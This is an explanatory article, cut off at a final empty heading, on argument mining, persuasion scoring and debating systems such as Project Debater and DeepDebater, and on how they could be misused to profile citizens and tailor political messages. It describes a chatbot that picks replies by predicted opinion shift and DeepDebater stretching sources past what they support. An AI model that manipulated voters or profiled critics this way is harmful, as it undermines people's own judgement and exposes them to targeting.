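# Misuse of argument technology in political persuasion and mass analysis of political speech

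## What argument technology does and how it could be misused

Argument technology is software that finds arguments in text, breaks them into parts, and compares and rates them. Newer forms also write arguments. The largest branch is argument mining, the automatic extraction of arguments from ordinary language, which has had its own annual workshop since 2014. Most of this work has useful purposes. Researchers use it to study debates too long to analyse by hand, and some writing tools use it to comment on students' essays. *Towards Argument Mining for Social Good* (Vecchi, Falk and colleagues, 2021) proposes using it to help moderators of online citizens' forums, where participants try to reach a decision together.

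A campaign could use argument technology to learn which reasons persuade which voters, and a government could use the same software to identify which citizens argue against it and on what grounds. Both uses involve the same technical steps, which a short exchange about taxes can illustrate.

### Taking an argument apart

An argument has at least a claim, which the speaker wants others to accept, and a premise, which is a reason the speaker gives for it. *Who Argues What?* (La Cava, Monea and Greco, 2026), a study of US presidential debates, gives the example "We must reduce taxes because families are struggling." The claim is "We must reduce taxes" and the premise is "families are struggling". The word "because" is part of neither, but it is a good clue that the two are connected.

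A premise supports its claim, but arguments can also attack one another. Suppose an opponent replies, "Lower taxes would hurt those same families, because the town would have to close its clinics." The reply has its own claim and premise, and as a whole it attacks what the first speaker said.

To produce this analysis from a raw transcript, argument mining software first finds the passages that contain arguments, discarding ones like a candidate's "Good evening, and thank you for having me." It then marks where each part of an argument begins and ends, so that "We must reduce taxes" and "families are struggling" become separate units. Next, it labels each unit as a claim or a premise. Last, it links the units by deciding whether two of them are related and, if so, whether one supports or attacks the other. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), a language model test built from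 33 older datasets, treats these two decisions as separate tasks. *Can Large Language Models perform Relation-based Argument Mining?* (Gorur, Rago and Toni) combines them into one, with "neither" as a possible answer.

The labels describe roles, so they depend on context. "Families are struggling" is a premise here, but if the speaker had added "because rents have doubled", it would also be a claim with its own premise. Ajjour and colleagues therefore give a model the surrounding sentences along with the one it has to label.

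*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of attacking an argument. A rebuttal denies something the first speaker said, as in "Families are not struggling, wages are up." An undercut grants the premise but disputes the step from premise to claim. The reply about clinics is closer to an undercut, since the opponent accepts that families are struggling but denies that this is a reason to cut taxes.

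Their system can also use a language model to supply the premises a speaker left out. In the tax example, the missing premise is roughly that lower taxes would leave struggling families better off, which the opponent disputes. People leave premises unsaid mostly because everyone shares them, but sometimes, as Pirozelli and colleagues point out, because they don't want them examined. Supplying a missing premise adds words to the record that the speaker never said, which is harmless in a logic class but can be harmful in a file on a named person.

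A system with every function switched on might hold this record of the exchange:

| | First speaker | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | We must reduce taxes | Lower taxes would hurt those same families |
| Premise | families are struggling | the town would have to close its clinics |
| Relation | premise supports claim | premise supports claim; the reply attacks the first speaker's argument |
| Stance on tax cuts | for | against |
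| Rhetorical strategy | appeal to sympathy | appeal to fear |

The stance row comes from stance detection, which classifies a text as for, against or neutral on a given issue. Unlike a relation, which connects two pieces of text, a stance connects a text to an issue, so a placard reading "No more tax cuts" has a stance even though it contains no reasons to mine. A rhetorical strategy is a recognisable way of making a case, such as giving an example, citing an authority or, as the opponent does here, raising a fear.

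Argument quality rating grades an argument or picks the better of two, but "better" can mean different things. Vecchi and colleagues object to equating quality with persuasiveness, because a contribution that raises an overlooked side of a problem can improve a discussion without persuading anyone. A grader trained to predict persuasiveness measures something different from quality in this sense, and a campaign could use it to choose its messages.

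Argument generation is the reverse of mining. The software takes an issue and a side and writes the case. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Computational Argumentation* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) combined mining and generation. In one set-up, one model picked out the claims in a debate speech and a second wrote a counterargument to each. Given the tax speech, such a pipeline could produce something like the reply about clinics.

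### One model that takes instructions

Until a few years ago, each of these tasks needed its own labelled examples and its own trained classifier. Labelling was slow and required skill. *Argument Mining* (Lawrence and Reed, 2019) mentions a team that spent more than 7,000 hours mapping the debate over whether computers can think. The classifiers also worked poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. *Large Language Models in Argument Mining* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained to find claims in student essays failed on biomedical abstracts.

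Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and then follow written instructions, removed much of that labour. Li and colleagues describe the field's move from separate classifiers to prompts. Ajjour and colleagues turned 46 existing tasks into prompts for a single model, and their prompt for dividing up a document is one sentence long. ARGUS, a tool by Caputo, Greco and La Cava, runs the whole mining sequence with whichever open or commercial model the user chooses. Pirozelli and colleagues find that models lose the overall structure when they have to do everything in one pass, so they split the job into a series of prompts. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) reports that models with extra training on argument data still get the best results on standard datasets. But someone with no training data can now get a usable analysis, which was not true in 2019.

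It is harder to say how usable these systems are. Ajjour and colleagues scored eleven models with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls both when a system gives wrong answers and when it misses right ones. The best model, GPT-4.1 with a few worked examples in the prompt, averaged 0.60 on argument mining, 0.66 on stance and related tasks, and 0.48 on argument quality. These scores probably understate what a user could get in late 2026, because the models are a generation or more old and, in tasks that involve marking passages, a boundary one word off counts as a miss.

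The models' specific errors are more informative than their average scores. One model, asked in 3,000 cases whether an argument was better or worse than another, answered "better" 89% of the time. That model and one other mislabelled plain appeals to emotion as different fallacies. Among three open models examined more closely, the best score for spotting personal attacks in forum posts was 0.87, while the best for finding fallacies in presidential debates was 0.13. On this evidence, rhetorical strategy, the bottom row of the table, is the least trustworthy category, and also the one that someone profiling speakers would most want.

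### From collected speech to delivered message

To misuse argument technology, someone would first collect speech, such as debate transcripts, forum posts or letters to a ministry, and use argument mining software to structure it. An analyst or a program would then profile the speakers, or an audience like them, inferring their beliefs, or what would persuade them, from how the speakers argue. A model would write arguments to fit the profile. The operator would test these arguments, keep the ones that work, and deliver them in advertisements, posts or conversations.

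The evidence for these links is uneven. Researchers routinely collect and structure speech. Profiling has a precedent in OpinioNetIt, a 2012 research system described by Lawrence and Reed. It used news pages and other web documents to map who held which opinion on controversial topics. Its precision was 0.72, meaning that about seven in ten of its classifications were right. Argument mining is meant to add people's reasons for their opinions, which Lawrence and Reed present as its advantage over opinion mining. A profile that included reasons would record that the first speaker supports tax cuts and argues from family hardship, and a campaign might guess that a message about school meals would reach him. That guess is rhetorical profiling, and it can be wrong even if the profile labels all his arguments correctly.

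*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) directly demonstrates the testing link. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which scores candidate replies by how far each is predicted to shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest score. With open models, this raised the average effect by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, and no person had to read the candidates.

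The same experiments suggest that profiling people does little to help influence them. Giving the model information about the individual added less than half a point on average. In one version, that information included the person's own written explanation of their view, which is about as close as these experiments came to rhetorical profiling. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

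An organisation that carries out one step of this process does not necessarily carry out the others. It may, for example, generate messages by machine without knowing anything about how its readers argue. Few of the documented cases involve academic argument mining.

Argument technology can cause two different harms. When it is used to profile people and then send them tailored messages, it can influence what they believe or do. When it is used only for profiling, nobody receives a message, but somebody now has a list of who opposes a tax cut and why, and can use it to question those people, pass them over or exclude them. Small persuasive effects do not lessen this second harm, which involves no persuasion. A campaign that misreads a voter wastes a message, but a citizen whom a classifier wrongly labels as hostile suffers the consequences personally and may never learn of the error.

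### Persuasion and manipulation

Trying to change minds by argument is a normal part of politics, so an objection to machine influence has to identify which kind of influence is wrong. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) try to do this in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* by dividing persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves.

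The division matters because manipulation, on their account, is harmful in itself, whatever its outcome, since it gets around people's judgement. Rational persuasion does no harm of that sort, though it can still end badly. In their example, good arguments persuade someone to feed a child a nutritious meal, but the person doesn't know that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

This is hard to apply to the clinics. The opponent's warning that the town would have to close them is a relevant fact if it is true, and deception if the opponent knows that the budget covers them. But a campaign could also send a true warning only to the parents of sick children, in the most frightening words it can find. El-Sayed and colleagues list fearmongering among manipulative strategies, yet they also cite work that treats emotion as a proper part of reasoning, and a parent has good reason to fear losing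 a clinic. They concede that the line is "hard to sustain in practice", because one speaker often does both things at once. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the medical evidence and also shames the client's body.

Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation must be covert. One influential definition requires it, but critics have produced counterexamples, and El-Sayed and colleagues leave covertness out of their own definition. They do count a false identity as deception. A safeguard that only reads text can't detect this, since an honest argument posted under an invented name looks the same as one from a real neighbour. They consider personalisation, which means adapting a message to what the sender knows or infers about the recipient, nearly harmless in itself. Choosing reasons that matter to the listener is part of arguing well. But personalisation also makes manipulation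 more effective, for instance by directing frightening messages at anxious people.

Simon uses "persuasion" more narrowly, to mean giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. That usage seems better for political cases because it leaves a name for what campaigns are supposed to do. It also suggests a workable test, which is whether the recipients, knowing what they were told and by whom, could have checked the reasons and rejected them. The test is rough because a message made up of true, checkable sentences can still mislead by what it omits, as in selective quotation.

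### How researchers measure an effect

Whether a message is persuasive in either sense is a matter for experiment. Researchers assign people at random to receive the message or to join a comparison group, and afterwards ask everyone how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference between them beyond chance comes from the message. The effect is a subtraction:

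effect = average agreement of those who received the message − average agreement of the comparison group

If the comparison group averages 50 on "The government should cut taxes" and people who talked to a chatbot average 58, the effect is 8 percentage points.

The choice of comparison group matters. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), some comparison participants watched a video unrelated to politics. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), they chatted with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling. This also controls for any effect of simply talking to a machine.

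An average shift of eight points could mean that everyone moved by eight points or that one person in ten moved by eighty, so it does not show that 8% of people changed sides. Someone who goes from 30 to 38 still opposes the tax cut. Yes-or-no answers and scales can give different results even within one experiment. When *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared human campaign videos with a chatbot, the videos had a small advantage on the scale and no detectable one on the yes-or-no measure.

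Detecting small effects requires very large samples. Suppose answers vary between people with a standard deviation of 25 points, and each group has 1,000 members. The standard error of the difference is then √(25²/1000 + 25²/1000), or about 1.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.2 points either side of the estimate. An effect of eight points would be easy to detect with groups of this size, but the half point that Hackenburg and colleagues attribute to personalisation would not. They could detect it only because their three experiments had nearly 77,000 participants.

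An opinion reported right after a conversation may also fade, or may never affect what the person does. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* examines behaviour, using chatbots that tried to get participants to sign real petitions. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were paid to take part and had to stay for at least two turns of conversation, which no campaign can require of voters.

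## Mapping who argues what in political debates

Researchers who mine political arguments often test their methods on the televised debates between candidates for US president and vice-president. For *Yes, we can!* (2019), Haddadan, Cabrio and Villata collected transcripts of 39 debates, from Kennedy and Nixon in 1960 to Clinton and Trump in 2016, and had annotators mark the claims and premises. Later versions extended the collection to 2020, for a total of 44 debates, and added labels for fallacies, which are faulty or misleading moves in an argument. In September 2026, La Cava and colleagues added the people, parties, laws and events that the speakers mention.

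The premises are often statistics or details from the candidate's own past. In 1976, for example, Jimmy Carter said he understood the limits of atomic power because he had been a nuclear engineer. Candidates also make many claims without giving a reason, so claims outnumber premises.

The annotators often disagreed about which statements were claims and which were premises. Haddadan and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.57 for whether a sentence contained any argument and 0.40 for telling claims from premises. In 2008, for example, Barack Obama said that John McCain's mortgage plan could be a giveaway to banks. That statement was a premise for his disagreement with McCain, but on its own it would be a claim. Any model trained on these labels learns just one way of settling such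 disagreements.

### Tagging arguments and names together

La Cava and colleagues' method processes one turn at a time. A turn is everything a speaker says before someone else speaks. A small open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, receives the turn and the speaker's name, then copies the turn word for word and inserts tags. When Donald Trump says "Iran is taking over Iraq", the correct output has claim tags around the sentence and location tags around each country's name.

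The researchers trained the model on 6,682 turns paired with correctly tagged versions, adjusting it to make each next piece of the correct version more likely. Changed words, missing tags and wrong labels all counted against it. When they removed the tags from the output on new turns, the best model, Mistral 7B, had kept the original text intact in 96% of them. The work needed only two graphics cards with 15 gigabytes of memory each, so a campaign could afford to repeat it.

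The full dataset has 8,353 turns, 17,289 claims, 14,230 premises and 39,281 entities, which are eight kinds of names and references, including people, parties, places and laws. People marked the claims and premises, while Google's Gemini marked the entities. The researchers ran Gemini three times and kept the majority answer. Three experts independently tagged a sample and largely agreed with the result. In the published examples, the speaker's name at the start of each turn is also tagged. If that holds throughout, nearly half of the 17,063 person tags only identify the speaker, which probably makes finding names look easier than it is.

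The researchers compared joint tagging with two specialised models run one after the other. They scored both approaches with F1, which falls when labels are wrong or missed. A word counts as correct only if both its argument label and its entity label are correct.

| What the system had to get right | Joint tagging | Best two-model sequence | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where arguments and entities begin and end | 0.644 | 0.506 | 27.3% |
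| The same, plus the type of each | 0.464 | 0.327 | 41.9% |

The larger gain is on the harder test, where the better system still scores below 0.5. La Cava and colleagues give two reasons why sequences of models do worse. Each model learns only its own kind of tag, so it cannot use names as clues to claims, or the reverse. The second model also has to copy text that already contains tags, and it sometimes deletes them. Joint tagging hardly improves the detection of arguments themselves, scoring 0.745 on argument boundaries against 0.736 for a model trained on arguments alone.

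Many errors occur at the start of a claim or premise, where the model is less accurate than in the middle. It also mislabels some passages. In a 2004 debate, the moderator asked what the candidates had learned from the women in their families, and the model tagged the question as a premise. Some names are ambiguous even to people, since "the President" can mean the office or a particular man. Scores fell by 2.4% to 5.0% on nine debates that were not in the training data, so the model had not simply memorised that data. But the score of 0.464 in the table dropped to 0.170 when the model received twenty turns at once.

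The output does not show which argument is a reply to which, or what a speaker thinks of the people he names. Joe Biden was defending Barack Obama when he said that something was "just simply not true about Barack Obama", but a chart of claims that mention Obama would count this defence alongside attacks by Obama's opponents. To separate them, an analyst would need stance detection or links between arguments, and the links are a weak point in the older data as well.

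### Finding fallacies and rewriting them

*DISPUTool 3.0* (Goffredo, Dore and colleagues, 2025) presents a public website that also flags arguments as fallacious. Visitors can browse the 44 debates with their human labels and see charts comparing two candidates by the number and type of their fallacies. The six types are personal attacks, appeals to emotion, appeals to authority, false causes, slippery slopes and slogans. Appeals to emotion make up 58% of the 2,744 labelled cases.

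Visitors can also submit their own text. The software finds its claims and premises, predicts which support or attack each other, and marks any fallacies. A version of Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, then rewrites each fallacious passage. On test data, the software's F1 scores were 0.79 for claims and premises, 0.69 for relations and 0.74 for fallacies. General-purpose models do worse at detecting fallacies. The open models in Ajjour and colleagues' tests did badly on debate fallacies, though in a different set-up, and *"The Facts Speak for Themselves"* (Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz, 2025) found that three GPT models performed poorly even on textbook examples.

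Goffredo and colleagues tested the rewriting in a small study in which 17 volunteers rated 15 rewritten arguments out of 5. The average scores were 4.03 for relevance, 4.17 for suitability and 3.76 for logical force. The ratings don't show whether the original arguments were fallacies. In one published example, Hillary Clinton said in 2016 that "very divisive, dark things" had been said about Muslims. DISPUTool labels this an appeal to emotion and offers a blander sentence about statements causing "division and concern", but Clinton may simply have described the campaign accurately.

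A rewrite can also remove the argument along with the emotion. In 2004 John Kerry argued that being gay is not a choice, and mentioned people who had married because it was the convention and had struggled for years. The rewritten version includes only that they "had issues for years" and omits the marriages, which were his evidence.

The published statistics also need checking. Goffredo and colleagues list 21,687 attacks and 3,835 supports between arguments in the debates. *From Debates to Diplomacy* (Poiaganova and Stede, 2025) gives almost the same two numbers for the same collection, but the larger one is for supports. This second version is more plausible, because candidates mostly give premises to back their own claims. A journalist who relied on Goffredo and colleagues' table could report that 85% of the links in presidential debates are attacks.

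### Scoring persuasive language

The Persuasion Index, by Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, measures the language of an argument without reconstructing its structure. It scores English text on 15 dimensions, such as evidence, politeness, emotion and urgency, using 55 smaller features. Most of these are word lists and simple rules. For many features, the score depends on r, the number of matches per 100 words:

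score = 1 − e^(−0.5r)

Two matches per 100 words give a score of about 0.63, and each further match adds less than the last. Each dimension's score is the average of its feature scores, so an analyst can trace it to particular words.

To test whether the scores measure what their names suggest, the researchers showed people pairs of texts, one that scored high on a dimension and one that scored low. People chose the higher-scoring text as showing more of the quality in 86.2% of 289 comparisons. That is encouraging, but telling a high-scoring text from a low-scoring one is easier than ranking two ordinary speeches.

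Predicting actual persuasion was harder. The index reached an F1 of 0.77 in predicting which of two arguments was judged more convincing, while GPT-4o reached 0.84 without any training examples. On replies from a forum where users mark what changed their minds, the index scored 0.59 and GPT-4o scored 0.49, but the index was right only 58.5% of the time. The useful features also varied by subject. For example, evidence mattered a lot in arguments about banning plastic bottles, while emotion mattered more in some others.

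The index does not check facts, so a false claim full of statistics and names of institutions can score well on evidence. It also handles irony poorly. A high score on "propaganda", one of its 15 dimensions, means only that the text matched certain word patterns.

### From candidates to forum users

Researchers can apply much the same analysis to people posting on a gardening forum as to political candidates. Unlike candidates, most of these people don't expect scrutiny or have staff to answer it. In *ArguSense*, Irani, Faloutsos and Esterling (2024) collected more than 205,000 posts by over 35,000 users of four farming and gardening forums on Reddit. They used keywords to find threads about genetically modified crops, and a classifier to sort their posts into arguments for, arguments against and posts with no argument. The software then grouped similar arguments and ranked posts by their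 importance in the discussion.

The classifier labeled about 27% of the 22,537 posts in those threads as containing an argument. Its F1 score was 0.63, measured on a public benchmark rather than on farming posts. ChatGPT had the same score on that benchmark, but the two systems agreed only moderately on individual cases (kappa 0.46). The choice between them might not matter much for a summary of a whole forum, but it could determine whether a particular user is recorded as an opponent of modified crops.

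Some of the analysis transfers between settings. Poiaganova and Stede trained models on US presidential debates and tested them on speeches to the UN Security Council. Their better model scored 0.78 at finding sentences with arguments, close to the 0.82 it reached after training on UN speeches. Telling claims from premises transferred about as well, but identifying the relations between them did not.

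Both of those settings are formal, and results are worse across a wider range of texts. In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) trained four language models of an older, smaller kind on each of 17 datasets, including the presidential debates and several online forums, and tested them on the others. In 97% of these tests, the model scored below 0.79, the average for models tested on the kind of data they had trained on. They then removed about half the words in each sentence, including words such as "because" and "therefore". Three of the four models scored almost the same as before, which suggests that they had been recognising the topic of a sentence more than its reasoning.

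Argument classifiers can also do poorly on personal writing. Köckritz, İlgen and Hattab (2025), in *Reasoning Under Distress*, trained a classifier on essays and applied it to Reddit posts about mental health. Its F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.49, and for claims alone it was 0.32. The posters mostly described what had happened to them, and software trained to find an essay's thesis will often miss the main point of a story.

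The setting also affects how people argue. *Comparing and Modeling Argumentation in German Political Communication across Arenas* (Vikhrova, Kühling and colleagues, 2026) compares German parliamentary speeches, health committee meetings and government press conferences about COVID-19. Evidence such as data or studies made up 16.7% of the justifications in press conferences but only 5.7% in committee, where the researchers had expected more of it. The speakers also differed, so the setting may not explain the whole gap, but anyone who profiles a person from one kind of occasion could easily mistake its conventions for that person's character. Many of the language models the researchers tested also tended to find arguments in texts that contained none. On a forum where most posts contain no argument, such models would attribute to people reasons they never gave.

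When the analysis works, it reveals people's reasons as well as their topics and positions. Irani and colleagues quote two arguments against genetically modified crops. In one, a user worries that a single disease could wipe out a crop if all the plants share the same genes. The other, which is the software's summary of a group of similar arguments, blames Monsanto and Bayer and links the weedkiller used on these crops to cancer. A topic list would put both under modified crops, and stance detection would mark both as against. But the reasons differ, so evidence of genetic variety might reassure someone worried about disease and would probably do nothing for someone who distrusts the companies. The reasons also suggest which allies each person might accept. Rhetorical profiling starts with inferences like these, though Irani and colleagues studied discussions rather than individuals and did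 not test whether knowing someone's reasons helps to change their mind.

### One record, several uses

Suppose records of political debates list each speaker's claims, premises, named people and laws, and suspected fallacies. A journalist could use them to find promises that a candidate never justified, or check whether the candidate gave different reasons for the same policy in different years. A rival campaign could run the same searches to prepare attacks. Such opposition research is normal in politics, and voters may benefit when it exposes a real contradiction. It becomes misleading when the campaign quotes a claim without the premise that qualified it.

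Fallacy labels are easier to abuse because they sound like impartial verdicts. A campaign could run only its opponent's speeches through a detector and publish the total, or announce that a rival had scored high on "propaganda". The human-labelled debates average about 62 fallacies each. If a quarter of a detector's flags were wrong, which is plausible with an F1 score of 0.74, about 15 of 62 would be false, enough to put the wrong candidate ahead in a close comparison. Goffredo and colleagues built DISPUTool for researchers and the public and report no such misuse, so the risk is inferred from what the tool produces. La Cava and colleagues ask people to treat such software as an aid to analysis and not as a basis for decisions.

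The same records about ordinary people have fewer legitimate uses, and the people in them have less chance to reply. Elguendouze, Anastasiou and colleagues (2025), in *AM4DSP*, have added argument mining to an online platform for public deliberation, where a moderator might want to know which concerns a discussion has missed. For that purpose the software can discard usernames once it has grouped the arguments, but a campaign looking for persuadable voters or a government screening its critics would keep the usernames.

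## Debating machines from Project Debater to DeepDebater

Once software has collected arguments, another program can assemble them into a speech for whichever side the user picks. IBM's Project Debater was the first system to do this live against expert human debaters. Noam Slonim, an IBM researcher, had the idea in 2011, and his team described the finished system in *Nature* in 2021. DeepDebater, released in November 2025, does a similar job with large language models. Neither system's developers report any use in a political campaign, so the danger to politics is an inference from what the systems can do.

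### How Project Debater made its case

Project Debater drew mainly on about 400 million newspaper and journal articles, which contain close to 10 billion sentences. It had fifteen minutes to prepare for a debate, too little to analyse every sentence. *Corpus Wide Argument Mining* (Ein-Dor, Shnarch and colleagues, 2019) describes how the software first searched for sentences with a promising pattern. One pattern was a word associated with research, followed by "that", the debate topic and a word with a positive or negative tone, in that order, with other words allowed in between. For gambling, this search found a sentence about research warning "that gambling is a public health issue with potential for harm".

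The searches collected up to 12,000 sentences for each of two kinds of evidence, studies and expert testimony. A classifier then ranked the sentences by how likely each was to be evidence for or against the motion. To train it, the researchers had people label its top-ranked sentences, retrained it on the labels and repeated this until they had 198,457 labelled sentences. *Project Debater APIs* (Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues, 2021) reports that, on test topics, 95% of the classifier's 40 highest-ranked sentences were correctly identified as evidence.

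A debating system needs such high precision because errors add up over a speech. If a speech uses three pieces of evidence and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27

At 95% it is still about 14%. "Right" here means only that the sentence is evidence on the topic. The labellers did not judge whether the study was sound, so a false finding could pass if a newspaper had reported it in the usual way. A separate classifier decided which side each argument supported. It was right 92% of the time, and its errors could put the opponent's arguments into Project Debater's speech.

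The system also had thousands of argument fragments that experts had written for use on many topics. In Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, Slonim gives the example that an opponent of banning either alcohol or the organ trade can warn that a ban will create a black market. *Argument Invention from First Principles* (2019) finds that professional debaters often use such stock arguments too. It is hard to know when one applies. A ban on internet cookies, for example, would be unlikely to create a black market in cookies. Slides from IBM Research show that the software could sensibly offer adoption as an alternative to surrogacy, but that it misapplied the same kind of argument when it offered global cooling as a "welcome alternative" to global warming.

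For rebuttals, the software mostly tried to predict what the opponent would say and then checked whether the opponent had said it. *Towards Effective Rebuttal* (2019) mined the articles for claims supporting the other side and looked for them in the opponent's speech. Another method used claims and replies written in advance. For *A Dataset of General-Purpose Rebuttal* (2019), an experienced debater wrote pairs with blanks for the topic and the proposed action, and the researchers expanded her set to 55. One claim, that a measure "will encourage better choices", would fit almost any policy.

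In the version Bar-Haim and colleagues describe, the final component kept well-rated arguments for the chosen side, grouped them under the most common points and wrote a paragraph on each, with light rephrasing and some connecting text. The ratings came from a model trained on people's judgements of whether a sentence would suit a speech. Its scores correlated only moderately with those judgements (0.52, where 1 is perfect).

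### The 2019 debate and the Nature evaluation

Project Debater first debated in public in June 2018, on topics that IBM had chosen from a curated list, as IBM Research acknowledges in *AI learns the art of debate*. In the debate on telemedicine, nine audience members changed their position in Project Debater's favour.

Project Debater's best-known debate took place in San Francisco in February 2019, before an audience of about 800. It debated Harish Natarajan, who held the record for debate competition victories, on the motion that the government should subsidise preschools. Each side gave a four-minute opening speech, a four-minute rebuttal and a two-minute summary. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained more votes won. Natarajan won, but spectators said the machine had done more to enrich their knowledge (Carville and Kahn, 2019, *IBM's AI 'Miss Debater'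 Was Strong on Facts, Short on Emotion*).

Project Debater cited a lot of research, while Natarajan argued that such subsidies often become giveaways to the middle class. But in the recording from MPR News (2019), the machine's speech also attacks its opponents' motives with the question of whether they would "prefer poor people on their doorsteps", begging. This does not answer Natarajan's point about who receives the money.

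The vote is weak evidence about persuasion. The audience had come to IBM's own conference, and there was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the shift came from either speaker. In a broader evaluation in *Nature*, fifteen raters assessed speeches by Project Debater and three expert human debaters on nearly 80 topics. The machine's opening speeches did well, but overall it scored slightly below the humans. Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans* describes the raters as a virtual audience, whereas Reason's *Humans Defeat A.I. in Debate. For Now* describes expert analysts who read transcripts without knowing which side was human. Either way, they judged the quality of the speeches, and the result does not show whether the speeches would have changed anyone's opinion.

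In April 2021 a *Nature* editorial predicted that debating systems would one day have better oratory and "recourse to emotive appeals", which it considered more effective than facts and logic at winning converts, "especially for false claims". It called for trials like those for new drugs, for regulation if necessary, and for people to know when they are arguing with a machine. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told the journal that people have a right to know this, above all when the machine is trying to influence them. Reason goes further and would make developers who conceal the machine liable for any harm it causes.

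Disclosure was no problem in San Francisco, where the audience could see a black box on the stage, but it is harder to enforce once someone copies a machine's speech into a forum post. The comparison with drugs implies a higher standard, because a drug trial measures effects on people, including harmful ones, before the product goes on sale. An equivalent trial of Project Debater would have tested whether listeners changed their minds, whether they came to believe anything false, and how long the effects lasted, none of which can be learned from ratings of speeches.

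### From the stage to surveys

IBM also offered parts of the system separately. Bar-Haim and colleagues describe twelve web services, free for academic use and available to businesses under licence. The services include stance detection, argument rating, speech writing and key point analysis. Key point analysis reduces thousands of comments to a short list of points and counts how many sentences match each one.

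The published examples include political speech. The city of Austin, Texas, asked residents what one thing they would tell the mayor, and IBM's tutorial shows how to extract the main points from the 2016 answers and see how common each was a year later. Traffic was among the top complaints. IBM also ran the software on its own 2020 staff survey, in which more than 300,000 employees wrote over 550,000 sentences. For the television series *That's Debatable*, IBM condensed thousands of arguments from the public into key points and speeches for both sides.

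These are ordinary uses, and a mayor who receives thousands of comments probably needs something like this. But key point analysis also lists the sentences behind each point. If an organisation stores names with the answers, it can trace a point such as "management ignores staff" to the employees who wrote it. Bar-Haim and colleagues report no such use. A campaign could also reuse the television method by collecting voters' arguments and having the software turn the favourable ones into a speech.

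### DeepDebater's teams of agents

DeepDebater is a system for American policy debate, a school and college contest in which two teams argue over a proposed policy for about ninety minutes. Evidence counts for more than delivery. Debaters read from "cards", excerpts from published sources with a citation and a one-line summary called a tag. *OpenDebateEvidence* (Roush, Shabazz and colleagues, 2024) reports that debaters often write the tag first and then look for evidence to fit it. One card in the paper's collection presents a sociologist's article under a tag that begins "Capitalist accumulation is unsustainable, causes extinction".

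The user gives DeepDebater a topic, and groups of language-model agents, each instructed to do one job, produce every speech and cross-examination in the round. Some agents plan the case, some search a collection of more than three million cards, some write arguments around the cards found, and others criticise the results and request changes. Human debaters can take over any speech, and optional software adds synthetic voices and animated faces.

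Unlike Project Debater, which lightly edited sentences that people had written, DeepDebater writes new arguments. It leaves the text of each card unchanged but replaces the tag with an argument of its own. This makes the speeches easy to check against their sources, which do not always support the arguments. In one published round, the motion is that the United States, Canada and Mexico should form a union like the European Union. DeepDebater supports it with a commentary on organised crime as a global threat by Marina Caparini, then recently of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Caparini argues that fighting such crime requires international cooperation. DeepDebater's argument is that her text directly proves the need for a North American union. The expert and the quotation are real, but the conclusion goes far beyond her case for cooperation.

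The developers also warn that because debate rewards winning arguments, the agents may argue for an unlikely catastrophe over a modest but well-supported harm, as good human debaters often do. The cards end in 2022, so the developers instruct the agents to behave as if it were still that year.

A complete DeepDebater round cost $1 to $3 in August 2025, using GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. Adding voices raised the cost to $3 to $5, and adding animated faces raised it to $20 to $50. Project Debater took a large IBM team more than six years to build and required many specially labelled datasets. DeepDebater relied on a general-purpose model and evidence that students had already collected, so a small campaign could afford to build something similar.

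### Is DeepDebater superpersuasive?

The title of the paper that introduced DeepDebater calls it "superpersuasive," and the paper's evidence comes from two tests. Five debate coaches gave its material an average quality rating of 4.32, compared with 3.65 for material by human debaters. A language model judged 20 simulated rounds against human-written cases and declared DeepDebater the winner in 85% of them.

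That is 17 wins out of 20. With so few rounds, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95%, so DeepDebater probably does beat these cases more often than not with this judge. But the judge is a language model, and it may have picked DeepDebater because the text resembled its own or closely followed the expected format. The developers acknowledge both possibilities. The human coaches are a useful check, and they also preferred DeepDebater, but there were only five of them and the developers claim no statistical significance for their ratings.

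Neither test measured changes in opinion. Coaches know the conventions of policy debate and reward a case that cites evidence for every point. A voter might strongly dislike the same speech, especially since competitors often read their evidence very fast. The developers say that expert preferences may not match what persuades ordinary listeners or changes beliefs over time. In 2026 chatbots beat human debaters in controlled experiments, but those experiments tested other systems on a different task.

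The tests therefore don't justify the term "superpersuasive". They suggest that DeepDebater can cheaply produce policy debate cases that specialists and a language model rate above human ones. This is an advance on Project Debater, which lost to Natarajan and scored below human experts in the evaluation published in *Nature*, but the two systems' evaluations used different opponents, formats and judges, so they can't show how large the advance is.

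### The students behind the evidence

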